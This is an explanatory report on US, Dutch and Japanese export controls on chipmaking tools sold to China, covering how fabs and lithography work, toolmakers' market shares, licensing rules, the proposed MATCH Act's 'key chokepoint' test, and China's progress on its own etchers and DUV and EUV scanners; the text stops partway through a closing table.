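# Export controls on the chipmaking tools China lacks, and their reach over factories abroad

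## What are chipmaking tools, and what does an export control on them do?

Chipmaking tools, or semiconductor manufacturing equipment, are the machines that turn a blank disc of silicon into computer chips. An export control is a law that requires a firm to get its government's permission before selling certain products to certain countries or customers. The United States has used such controls since 2018 to keep some chipmaking tools away from Chinese factories, especially those used to make the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and Japan later did the same.

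Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion with the five biggest toolmakers in 2024, which was 39% of those firms' worldwide revenue, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a chip factory, or "fab", and single machines cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

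### From wafer to chip

A fab builds dozens or hundreds of chips at once, layer by layer, on a silicon disc called a wafer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, but most of those steps are part of one repeated cycle.

A deposition tool starts the loop by coating the wafer with a very thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. For chips with the smallest features, it may lay that film down one layer of atoms at a time. A coater/developer, or track, then spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the film. A lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and the track washes away the parts the light has made soluble. An etching tool then carves the film wherever the resist no longer covers it, usually with a plasma (dry etching). A cleaning tool strips off the leftover resist, and the loop repeats for the next layer.

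Other machines work in between. Ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Polishing tools grind the surface flat dozens of times, because a scanner cannot focus on a bumpy wafer. Inspection and metrology tools look for defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one below. If a fab catches a misplaced pattern before etching, it can strip the resist and print the pattern again, but it cannot undo the mistake after etching.

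With this many steps, small failure rates add up and lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each extra step spoils one chip in a thousand, a hundred extra steps spoil nearly one in ten.

Engineers grade a manufacturing process by its "node", a label such as 28 nm or 7 nm (nanometres, billionths of a metre). The number no longer matches the size of any particular feature, but a smaller one means more transistors in the same space. US rules class logic chips, the kind that compute, as "advanced-node" if they are made at 16/14 nm or smaller, and set separate thresholds for memory chips. Most AI chips are advanced-node chips.

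### Light, water and repeated patterning

How fine a pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens brings to the wafer. The factor k₁ accounts for everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25 because of the physics of optics.

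The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light. "Dry" scanners have air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps NA below 1. Immersion scanners use a film of water instead. Because water bends light more than air does, the lens can deliver a wider cone of light, raising NA to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, near its lower limit, this gives a half-pitch of 40 nm.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners shorten the wavelength instead, to 13.5 nm. The same calculation, at the standard machine's NA of 0.33, gives about 11 nm. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole light path has to run through a vacuum and off mirrors. According to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official, a laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light,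 and the machine has more than 100,000 parts and is shipped in three Boeing 747s. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV scanners, and it has never sold one to China. DUV machines still pattern most of the layers of every modern chip, including chips whose finest layers need EUV.

They can also print finer patterns than the formula allows if the fab exposes or processes the same layer several times. If a layer needs lines 40 nm apart, centre to centre, and the scanner can print them no closer than 80 nm, the fab prints every second line and etches it, coats the wafer again, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second set has to land within a few nanometres of the right place, or the spacing will be uneven.

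One variant avoids the alignment problem. The fab prints temporary lines 80 nm apart, deposits a film over them, and etches the film back until it remains only on the lines' sides. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls of film in place of each one. These walls are 40 nm apart, and repeating the process reduces the spacing to 20 nm. The fab uses further exposures to trim the walls into the shapes the circuit needs.

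Multiple patterning, which uses several exposures to print one layer, lets an older machine stand in for a newer one. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is widely reported to have made 7 nm chips for Huawei's phones with DUV equipment (Lin, *Beyond TSMC and EUV*). A layer that needs three exposures takes up the scanner three times, so each scanner turns out fewer wafers. Every round also adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring, which lowers yield because there are more chances to ruin the chip. IAPS says that older machines and less efficient processes let China make some AI chips, at lower quality and in smaller numbers. Because multiple patterning needs much more deposition and etching, a government that wants to block this workaround has to consider the tools for those steps as well as scanners.

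### Who makes the tools

Five firms hold 80–85% of the market for chipmaking tools: ASML in the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States; and Tokyo Electron in Japan. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market.

Market shares by type of tool are a better guide to who could withhold what. The fullest public count comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which adds up 2024 sales by supplier country. Envalith, a firm that covers Japanese stocks for investors, has 2025 figures for Tokyo Electron. Estimates of KLA's share of inspection and metrology differ. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts it at 73.8%, while the University of Iowa's Henry Fund (2026) uses about 60%. KLA is well ahead on either estimate,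 and its nearest large competitor, Applied Materials, had 9.8% in 24/7 Wall St.'s count.

| Firm | Home | Leads in | Share of that market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography; sole maker of EUV | Dutch share of lithography 79% (2024) | CSET |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition and polishing | US share of deposition 61%, of polishing 60% (2024) | CSET |
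| Lam Research | United States | Etching, also deposition and cleaning | US share of dry etching 59% (2024) | CSET |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coater/developers, also etching | 91% of coater/developers, 23% of dry etching (2025) | Envalith |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and metrology | 73.8% (2025) | 24/7 Wall St. |

Nikon of Japan also makes immersion scanners, though it had only about 9% of that market around 2021, by Lin's figures. The toolmakers also depend on suppliers. ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and told investors in its 2024 annual report that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. According to McGuire, the advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only American firms make.

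A big market share is only a clue to bargaining power. CSET warns that market shares lag behind innovation and are a poor guide to what a given company can build. This is one reason that choosing which tools to control requires a stricter test than market share.

### What a licence requirement does

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls on chipmaking tools. BIS publishes a list of controlled items. A firm that wants to ship one of them to a restricted destination applies for a licence, which BIS grants or refuses.

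The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS treats applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that it can still approve exports case by case. SMIC's history shows how loose a control can be in practice. In December 2020, BIS put the company on its Entity List, the register of foreign buyers it considers a security concern, but adopted a permissive licensing policy and went on approving tool sales. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports of all kinds to SMIC and Huawei.

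Controls differ in whom they cover. A countrywide control requires a licence to export a given item to any buyer in China. The United States has countrywide controls on more than three dozen kinds of tool used only in advanced production. An end-user control applies to named companies or facilities, and can cover much less advanced goods. For example, American firms need a licence to ship even ordinary tools to a Chinese fab that makes advanced-node chips. BIS also restricts some end uses, so a sale to an unlisted company needs a licence if the machine is likely to be used to make advanced AI chips.

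The choice between countrywide and end-user controls recurs throughout the policy debate. Many tools are "node-agnostic", meaning they work for both old and new processes. An end-user control lets toolmakers keep selling them to Chinese fabs that make chips for cars and washing machines. But it works only if the seller and BIS know who the buyer is, and according to IAPS, Huawei has used sprawling networks of affiliates to obtain immersion DUV machines. A countrywide control removes the need to identify the buyer, but it also blocks the harmless sales.

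American licence requirements also apply after goods leave the United States. If a dealer in Singapore buys a controlled American etching tool and later ships it to Shanghai, the second shipment is a re-export, and the dealer needs a US licence for it. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), Washington also claims authority over some machines that foreign firms build abroad with American technology. The controls cover specially designed components and servicing as well as whole machines. Servicing means installing, calibrating, repairing, updating or advising on a tool, in person or remotely. Fabs can keep the machines they already own, but McGuire says American companies halted all maintenance at China's advanced fabs after BIS restricted servicing.

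The present US rules arrived in three rounds. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. In October 2023 it tightened the chip thresholds, which Nvidia had designed around, and revised the tool specifications. In December 2024 it added 24 types of equipment and three software tools (The Asia Group, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). It also listed 140 more companies, restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to cover tools. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) found no substantive update since.

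### Why control the tools and not only the chips

The official purpose of BIS's 2022 and 2023 rules is to keep advanced chips and the equipment for making them out of foreign military use, according to the congressional audit office GAO (2024). The fuller argument is that America needs a lead in computing power, because whoever has more of it can train better AI models and run them at larger scale. China's armed forces, which published close to 3,000 AI-related contract notices in 2023 and 2024, want AI at the centre of how they fight. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

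Withholding finished chips protects that lead only while China cannot make its own. This is McGuire's central point, and it is why a ban on chips tends to lead to a ban on tools, and then on the parts of tools. Chips are also easier to smuggle than a scanner the size of a bus, because they are small and numerous. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the number of restricted chips already in China in 2023 at 40,000 to 50,000.

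IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1–2% of American companies' output. It is hard to say how much of that gap the tool controls caused, because the supply of memory can also limit Chinese output. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, but also an outside estimate of 800,000, with the higher output made possible by a stockpile of foreign memory. The Congressional Research Service also records the objection that controls push China to build its own industry faster. However, Beijing had made self-reliance its policy well before the controls.

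Others support tool controls because they worry about AI itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need if they agreed to stop or limit dangerous AI development. Its plan relies heavily on controlling chips, which, unlike software, are physical and countable, and its measures include restricting chipmaking equipment and inspecting fabs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a proposed agreement under which states would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track new ones from the time they leave the factory. This is feasible today because a handful of fabs make nearly all high-end AI chips. Barnett calls this concentration "a governance asset" and wants export controls on tools to preserve it. At a minimum, Barnett would have tools sold only to places likely to accept inspection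 later.

Both camps want advanced tools to stay scarce, but they would not judge every control the same way. Those guarding a lead would count each advanced fab in China as a loss, while those planning an agreement might tolerate a Chinese fab that inspectors can visit. Barnett expects any such agreement to centre on the United States and China. For those planning one, the bad outcome would be a complete Chinese tool industry that could equip new fabs anywhere without Dutch, Japanese or American parts. If controls hastened its development, they would undermine the scarcity they were meant to protect.

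A government has to decide which tools to withhold. A chip factory uses dozens of kinds, and Chinese firms already make some of them. Refusing to sell tools that the buyer can get at home mostly hurts the seller.

A new sales ban may come too late for some tools. Most of the immersion DUV scanners that ASML sold in 2024 went to China. Those machines will keep printing chips under any future ban unless a lack of parts and servicing stops them.

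An export control also has to stop production from moving to places it doesn't cover. American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have subsidiaries in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, and a control that binds a factory in California may not bind the same company's factory in Penang or a competitor in Tokyo. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026, is an attempt to address this by pressing allies to adopt the American rules.

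## What makes a tool a linchpin?

A linchpin tool is a machine or component that advanced chipmaking needs, that few firms outside China supply, and that China cannot yet make in volume at comparable quality. A chip factory that lacks one cannot run, however many other machines it owns. Spelled out, the test has five conditions:

1. Advanced chip production needs the tool.
2. Few firms supply it.
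3. All of those firms are in countries that could agree to withhold it.
4. China makes no comparable tool in volume.
5. A Chinese substitute would take years.

If a fab can make a chip without the tool, a ban raises its costs but doesn't stop it. This varies by chip. SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV, so EUV was not a linchpin at 7 nm. Working without EUV is much less practical at 5 nm. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites estimates that SMIC's process costs 40–50% more than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and that as few as 20% of the chips work. A high enough cost would stop production as effectively as having no workaround, but SMIC and Huawei have so far been willing to pay.

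If many firms supply the tool, governments have to persuade or police all of them. Even with only two or three suppliers, one government that stays out can undo the control, because its firms take the sales that the others give up (backfilling). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* says a control is only as strong as its "weakest link", and adds that an ally who joins late gives China time to stockpile. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the established forum for agreeing on controls, is little help because it works by consensus among more than forty member states, including Russia, as IAPS points out. Cooperation therefore depends on a few supplier countries dealing with each other directly.

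If China already makes a comparable tool in volume, a ban shifts the foreign firm's sales to a Chinese firm and the fab keeps running. A working prototype can't replace the foreign tool in this way, because a fab needs many machines that run all day with few faults.

If a substitute is only a year or two away, the ban delays China by only that long, and meanwhile gives the Chinese toolmaker customers who can't buy elsewhere. This condition is the hardest to check because it is a forecast. According to IAPS, ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market. ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10–15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. Copying can be faster than inventing, so ASML's history is only a rough guide to how long China will take.

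### The older test: foreign availability

American law already has a test of this kind, designed for removing controls. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an exporter can ask the agency to drop a national-security control on the ground that the target country can get the product elsewhere. The exporter's claim has to meet four criteria:

- The product is "available-in-fact": the country makes it or can obtain it from a third country.
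- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The quality is comparable. BIS compares function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life.
- The quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective. For China, this means enough to meet its military needs.

If the product meets all four, the government lifts the control unless the president overrides the finding on national security grounds. A president who does so must negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the supply.

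BIS has applied this test to a chipmaking tool. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI told the agency that China had its own anisotropic plasma dry etchers, which cut straight down into a film. In China, BIS staff visited a company that made such etchers and a chip factory that used one. In the resulting notice (Federal Register, 2015), BIS found that the Chinese machines were comparable and numerous enough to make the US control ineffective. That May, BIS (2015) made the etchers eligible for a licence exception. The finding applied to etchers at the performance level controlled at the time, so it doesn't show that China can match today's best etchers.

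### The MATCH Act's definition

The MATCH Act's term for a linchpin tool is "key chokepoint" equipment. The bill is still a proposal, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a 4 December report by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Its wording has changed several times, but the core definition still covers equipment or components that US export law reaches or could reach, and that no "country of concern" produces "in high volume and with capabilities comparable" to a specified foreign product. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are countries of concern. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State would decide what qualifies, in coordination with the Defense and Energy departments.

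This reverses part of the older test. Under the foreign availability rules, a Japanese etcher on sale in Shanghai is a reason to drop the American control. The MATCH Act counts only production in a country of concern, so the same etcher becomes a reason to put pressure on the Japanese government.

The standard for quantity differs too. An army may need few chips, so under the older rules a modest Chinese output could be enough to release a tool from controls. The bill's "high volume" standard suits an AI policy better, because the amount of computing power matters so much in AI. However, the bill sets no number for "high volume" and leaves the agencies to decide how to judge it.

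The definition is also looser than the five conditions. It requires that China lack a comparable tool in volume, but not that advanced chips need the tool, that few firms make it, or that a substitute is years away. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, assumed the last condition when the committee approved the bill in April. He said China "likely won't be able to" make its own chips without these tools "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The agencies could still apply the missing conditions, since their review is meant to find equipment that "warrant[s]" controls for national security.

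### Comparable to whose product?

The test for whether a Chinese tool is "comparable" has changed twice. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced, compared Chinese tools with the product of "the global market leader" on the day the bill became law, so a Chinese tool that caught up a year later would not have counted. In April, the sponsor's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) kept the market leader but dropped the date. In June, the sponsor offered a version of the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill. This version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), replaced the market leader's product with "the product sold by the United States and allied supplier countries".

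This could matter for immersion DUV scanners, which ASML and Nikon both make. If a Chinese firm matched Nikon's scanner but not ASML's, immersion scanners would clearly stay on the list under the April wording. Under the June wording, ASML's lawyers could argue that China now makes something comparable to a product an allied country sells. BIS could answer that "the product" means the best machine any ally sells. The June text doesn't settle this, so a tool may come off the list sooner than under the April wording.

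There is a good argument for each version. The April wording uses the market leader as the yardstick. This makes sense because a fab that has to use the second-best scanner makes fewer working chips, so China would still be dependent if it could copy only the second-best. But the firm that sells the most machines may not make the best ones. If a Chinese toolmaker came to lead a category through its huge home market, its tool would be compared with itself under the April wording and come off the list, even if American or Dutch machines were far better. The June wording avoids this. It also fits the purpose of the bill more closely, since controls only matter if the cooperating countries still have something worth withholding. Neither text defines "comparable", whereas the foreign availability rules at least specify what to compare.

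### Applying the test

A mask writer draws the circuit pattern onto a photomask, the master plate a scanner uses to project that pattern onto many wafers. A cryogenic etcher works at very low temperatures, which helps the plasma cut deep, narrow features with smooth walls. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate the market for cryogenic etchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

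According to McGuire, American and allied firms hold the entire market for the most advanced tools in inspection, mask making, lithography, etching and deposition. If so, all of these tools meet the condition about Chinese production. The table covers whole categories of tools, for which the answers vary more.

| Tool | Does advanced production need it? | Suppliers | Comparable Chinese tool in volume? | Linchpin? | Source |
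|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | At the leading edge, yes; at 7 nm, no | ASML only | No | Yes | IAPS |
| Immersion DUV scanner | Yes | ASML about 90% | No | Yes, though China owns many | American Enterprise Institute |
| Cryogenic etcher | For some deep, narrow features | Mainly Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | Unclear | Uncertain | Tom's Hardware |
| Coater/developer | Yes, for every patterned layer | Tokyo Electron 91% | Unclear | Probably | Envalith |
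| Mask writer | Yes | US and allied firms, for advanced masks | Not for advanced masks | Yes | McGuire |
| Inspection tool | Yes, to get a usable yield | US and allied firms, for advanced tools | Not for advanced tools | Yes, for advanced tools | McGuire |
| Ordinary etch and deposition tools | Yes | Many, some of them Chinese | Yes for ordinary etchers, by 2015 | No | Federal Register |

Some of these tools would be hard to control in practice. Coater/developers have the most concentrated supply after EUV, but nearly all of it comes from one Japanese company, so a control on them depends on the Japanese government. One mask can print a great many wafers, so a country needs far fewer mask writers than scanners, and even a few mask writers that got past the control would greatly weaken it.

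Congress changed its mind about cryogenic etchers. The bill as introduced named four kinds of equipment whose countrywide sale it would have banned: immersion DUV scanners, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools, and tools for through-silicon vias (vertical wires that connect stacked chips). The ban would have applied "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so it would have covered even the least capable machines of each kind.

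The bill alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad. Industry groups warned of lost exports and disrupted supply chains, according to National Technology News' *US lawmakers narrow scope of China chip curbs bill*. One expert called the bill a "runaway train" because it went beyond making allies match American controls and added new ones, Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April. The revised draft that Freifeld saw dropped the cryogenic ban but kept the one on immersion DUV.

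Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the change "somewhat cosmetic", since existing rules already kept these etchers from China's advanced fabs. But it also says those rules could still let a Chinese chipmaker buy one for an older fab. A countrywide ban would have closed that route but also blocked harmless sales. The objections in these reports were about cost and reach, so they leave open the linchpin question of whether advanced production in China could do without cryogenic etchers.

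### Targeting parts

A chipmaking tool is itself an assembly of bought-in parts, and some parts pass the linchpin test even when the finished machine fails it. Both the April and June texts tell the agencies to consider particular components, including:

- electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with electric charge while the tool works on it;
- deep ultraviolet light sources, such as those that ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer makes for its scanners;
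- optics and lasers, including the lenses and mirrors that carry the pattern to the wafer;
- radio-frequency power generators, which supply the energy for the plasma in etching and deposition tools, and the matching networks that keep that energy from reflecting back.

To leave one of these off the list, the agencies would have to certify that the government has "no information indicating" that it qualifies.

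A ban on selling finished ordinary etchers to China achieves little if Chinese firms make their own. But if those firms buy their power generators or chucks from America and Japan, a ban on the parts affects every etcher they build. One type of part can also go into many kinds of machine, and a part can give Washington legal authority over a foreign machine that contains it. Because worn parts need replacing, a ban on parts can affect machines already in China. The bill also targets Chinese toolmakers' dependence on foreign parts by treating their factories as restricted facilities, to which the United States and its allies would refuse to sell.

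Controlling parts has drawbacks. Parts, like chips, are easier to smuggle than whole machines. Toolmakers also tend to avoid relying on a single supplier. McGuire notes that they often design machines to accept competing parts from several vendors, and that Japan and the United States are the two largest sources. When Washington cut off most Chinese toolmakers from American parts, Japanese and other allied firms could keep selling to them. A part is a good target only if the countries that make it cooperate, and the more interchangeable it is, the more countries have to join.

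The American Enterprise Institute would control whole machines first and parts later. It accepts that China might buy restricted parts through other countries and assemble a scanner at home, but considers this much harder and slower than buying a finished one. That seems right for lithography, where fitting the parts together is much of the difficulty, but is less convincing for etching, where Chinese firms already know how to build the machine.

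### A short list or a broad one?

McGuire argues for a very broad list, under which the United States would ban sales to China of every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Inspectors can easily check wafer size, and a countrywide rule leaves fewer chances to divert a machine from a permitted fab to a forbidden one.

The drawback is that most fabs at 90 nm and below also use 300 mm tools, including many that make ordinary chips. McGuire counts this as an advantage because it could help keep China from dominating the market for older-generation chips. China's share of the world's older-generation chips was 34% in 2023 and may reach 47% by 2027. But that aim is separate from limiting AI chips, and people who support only one of the two have little reason to accept the drawbacks of pursuing both.

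When BIS (2023) revised its controls, it described its approach as "calibrated", interfering with commercial trade "no more than necessary". China supplied 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and 43% of Lam Research's in one recent quarter, according to The Next Web, though both companies expect those shares to fall even without the bill. This revenue helps pay for the research that keeps these firms ahead. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad controls also encourage Chinese fabs to replace American tools with tools from China or third countries. A fab manager who fears losing access to all American tools has a reason to replace even those that are still legal.

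Buyers outside China could suffer too. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* places the MATCH Act's most immediate commercial risk in memory chips, which were already booming when the bill appeared. The bill reduces this risk somewhat by exempting existing fabs in China owned by companies based elsewhere.

In principle, a short list of banned tools could achieve most of the effect of a long one. If a fab cannot operate without one tool, banning ten others adds nothing. A broad list helps if banning that tool doesn't stop the fab. The government may have misjudged what Chinese firms can build, or the fab may have bought the machine before the ban. The second possibility is real for immersion scanners, and it strengthens the case for controlling other tools that a new production line would need alongside them. It doesn't justify banning tools that China can already make, and the 300 mm rule would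 ban many of those.

### Fixed thresholds or regular review?

A government can define a controlled tool by what it does. The American Enterprise Institute recommends measurable limits on wavelength, lens aperture, immersion and overlay, which is how precisely a scanner lines up one layer with the next. Officials then don't have to prove what a buyer intends, and a company can check its product against the rule before signing a contract.

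But engineers can design around a numerical limit, as Nvidia's did. A toolmaker can likewise sell a machine that falls just short of the threshold, and the buyer can improve it after delivery. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese firms bought immersion scanners legally and upgraded them to make advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that lets these scanners do multiple patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools. A threshold therefore has to account for what a machine could do after an upgrade. The alternative is to control a whole category of machines regardless of performance, as the original bill did. This leaves no threshold to design around, but it also restricts less capable machines.

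Any list of tools goes out of date, but regular review can add a tool that has become important and drop one that China has learned to make. The April and June texts both require a new assessment every year for five years, and the June text also requires the agencies to consult allies. Reviews take time, however, and buyers who expect a tool to be listed have good reason to stock up first. BIS took seven months from SEMI's request to reach its finding on a single kind of etcher.

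Controls set by statute are even slower to change. ChinaTalk worries that the MATCH Act would make controls on tools "almost immutable", whereas an administration can alter today's rules at will. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the bill would expire after five years, but its annual review could not remove every item. Both the April and June texts set a minimum list of items that must stay controlled, taken from several entries in the US control list as they stood on 1 January 2026. Freifeld's report indicates that immersion scanners are still covered. Baumgartner's June text shortened the minimum list by dropping a clause that covered all equipment, software and parts already under a countrywide presumption of denial. As written, a tool on the minimum list would stay there even if a Chinese firm began selling an equally good one in volume.

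## Which tools can China make for itself, and do controls speed it up?

Chinese firms make tools for many of the steps in a chip factory, but are much further along with some than others. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) puts the Chinese-made share of tools installed at fabs in China at about 35% in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports figures from the Chinese research firm Jiwei that put the share at only about 23% by money spent. Chinese tools are probably cheaper on average and do simpler jobs.

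Neither number measures how close China is to running a fab without foreign tools. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, is aiming for 70% domestic tools but still depends on foreign ones to make its advanced memory (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

### What China sells in volume

China's strongest toolmakers work in etching, deposition and cleaning. Naura, in Beijing, sells all three kinds of machine, and AMEC, in Shanghai, is best known for etchers. Naura's revenue passed $1 billion in two of the four quarters before December 2024, according to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium judged that both companies were still well behind the cutting edge, even in their best products.

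*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) finds from 2025 data that Chinese firms steadily gained market share in tools for making chips, especially those for ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas. But they lost some share in every major category of tools for testing and packaging finished chips.

Growth has not made these firms very profitable. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, looked at the accounts of ten listed Chinese toolmakers for the first half of 2026. Nine increased their revenue, by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but their profit margins on sales mostly did not rise. The two largest jumps in reported profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Hsiao thinks it is largely settled that China can build such tools, but not whether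 it can build them at a profit. Thin margins may not slow China down much, because its government can cover the losses if it wants the tools badly enough.

The lithography machines China makes in volume are dry scanners. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) showed models of two of them at a trade fair in November 2026. The business newspaper 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) reports that, according to the company, more than 90% of key parts are domestic, and the machines have processed over ten million wafers on Chinese production lines and are available more than 92% of the time. SMEE says their image quality matches that of leading foreign machines of the same type, but their overlay and speed are slightly behind.

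These are a manufacturer's own figures, but even if they are all correct, the machines are an older type that uses 365 nm or 248 nm light. With k₁ at 0.28 and air between the lens and wafer, 248 nm light can't print a half-pitch below about 70 nm in one exposure, compared with 40 nm for an immersion scanner.

### Immersion DUV: a few machines on trial

China's immersion scanners are at the stage where a fab runs test wafers through a new scanner, usually starting with simple chips, and reports any faults to the manufacturer. The tests show whether the scanner can print the same pattern on thousands of wafers, quickly and with each layer in the right place.

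In September 2025, SMIC was testing a Chinese-made deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography tool from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). Yuliangsheng's shareholders include SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported links to Huawei, which denies any affiliation. In July 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna as the leader of a production effort that had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The effort planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

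Reports differ on how far this has gone. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had been delivered by the end of July. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The two companies share an address, so the two figures may cover the same machines.

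By any of these counts, China does not yet make immersion scanners in volume. SMIC and Huawei are trying out Chinese-made ones on simpler chips, but SMIC and other leading Chinese chipmakers still rely on ASML for production. Reuters' source said that the Aishengna machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has disclosed nothing about its operations, so outsiders cannot check this. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that ASML would lose only about 2.4% of its revenue even if China fully met its 2027 target.

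Forecasts put a machine good enough for AI chips much further off. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, forecasts that China will have a viable scanner capable of 7 nm by 2038. A twelve-year forecast is very uncertain, though, for a project that went from first reported tests to small-scale production in one year. James also notes that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, so a fab with a Chinese scanner would probably still need foreign photoresist.

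### EUV: light but no chips

China's EUV project is at an earlier stage. In late 2025 Reuters described a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that apparently included former ASML employees had built it partly from old components. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, according to Köhler's *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* (2026). The government's target for usable chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

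The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. Its output is 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines use sources of at least about 250 watts, so the prototype would take more than sixteen times as long to deliver the same amount of light to a wafer. The light source is only one part of the machine, and the other parts have to be of similar quality.

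Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect that some announcements are meant to attract state funding or to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip-optics business, called 15 years a "reasonable estimate" for China to catch up with ASML in EUV, but said that China's progress is hard to measure (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*).

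The forecasters may disagree less than it appears. The 2028 and 2030 dates are for usable chips, while Rohmund was talking about a Chinese machine that could replace ASML's. China could plausibly make a few very expensive EUV chips around 2030 and still be a decade from making them cheaply.

| Class of tool | What Chinese firms have | What they lack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching, deposition, cleaning | Volume sales and a growing market share | The most advanced machines | Rhodium Group; Tavenner |
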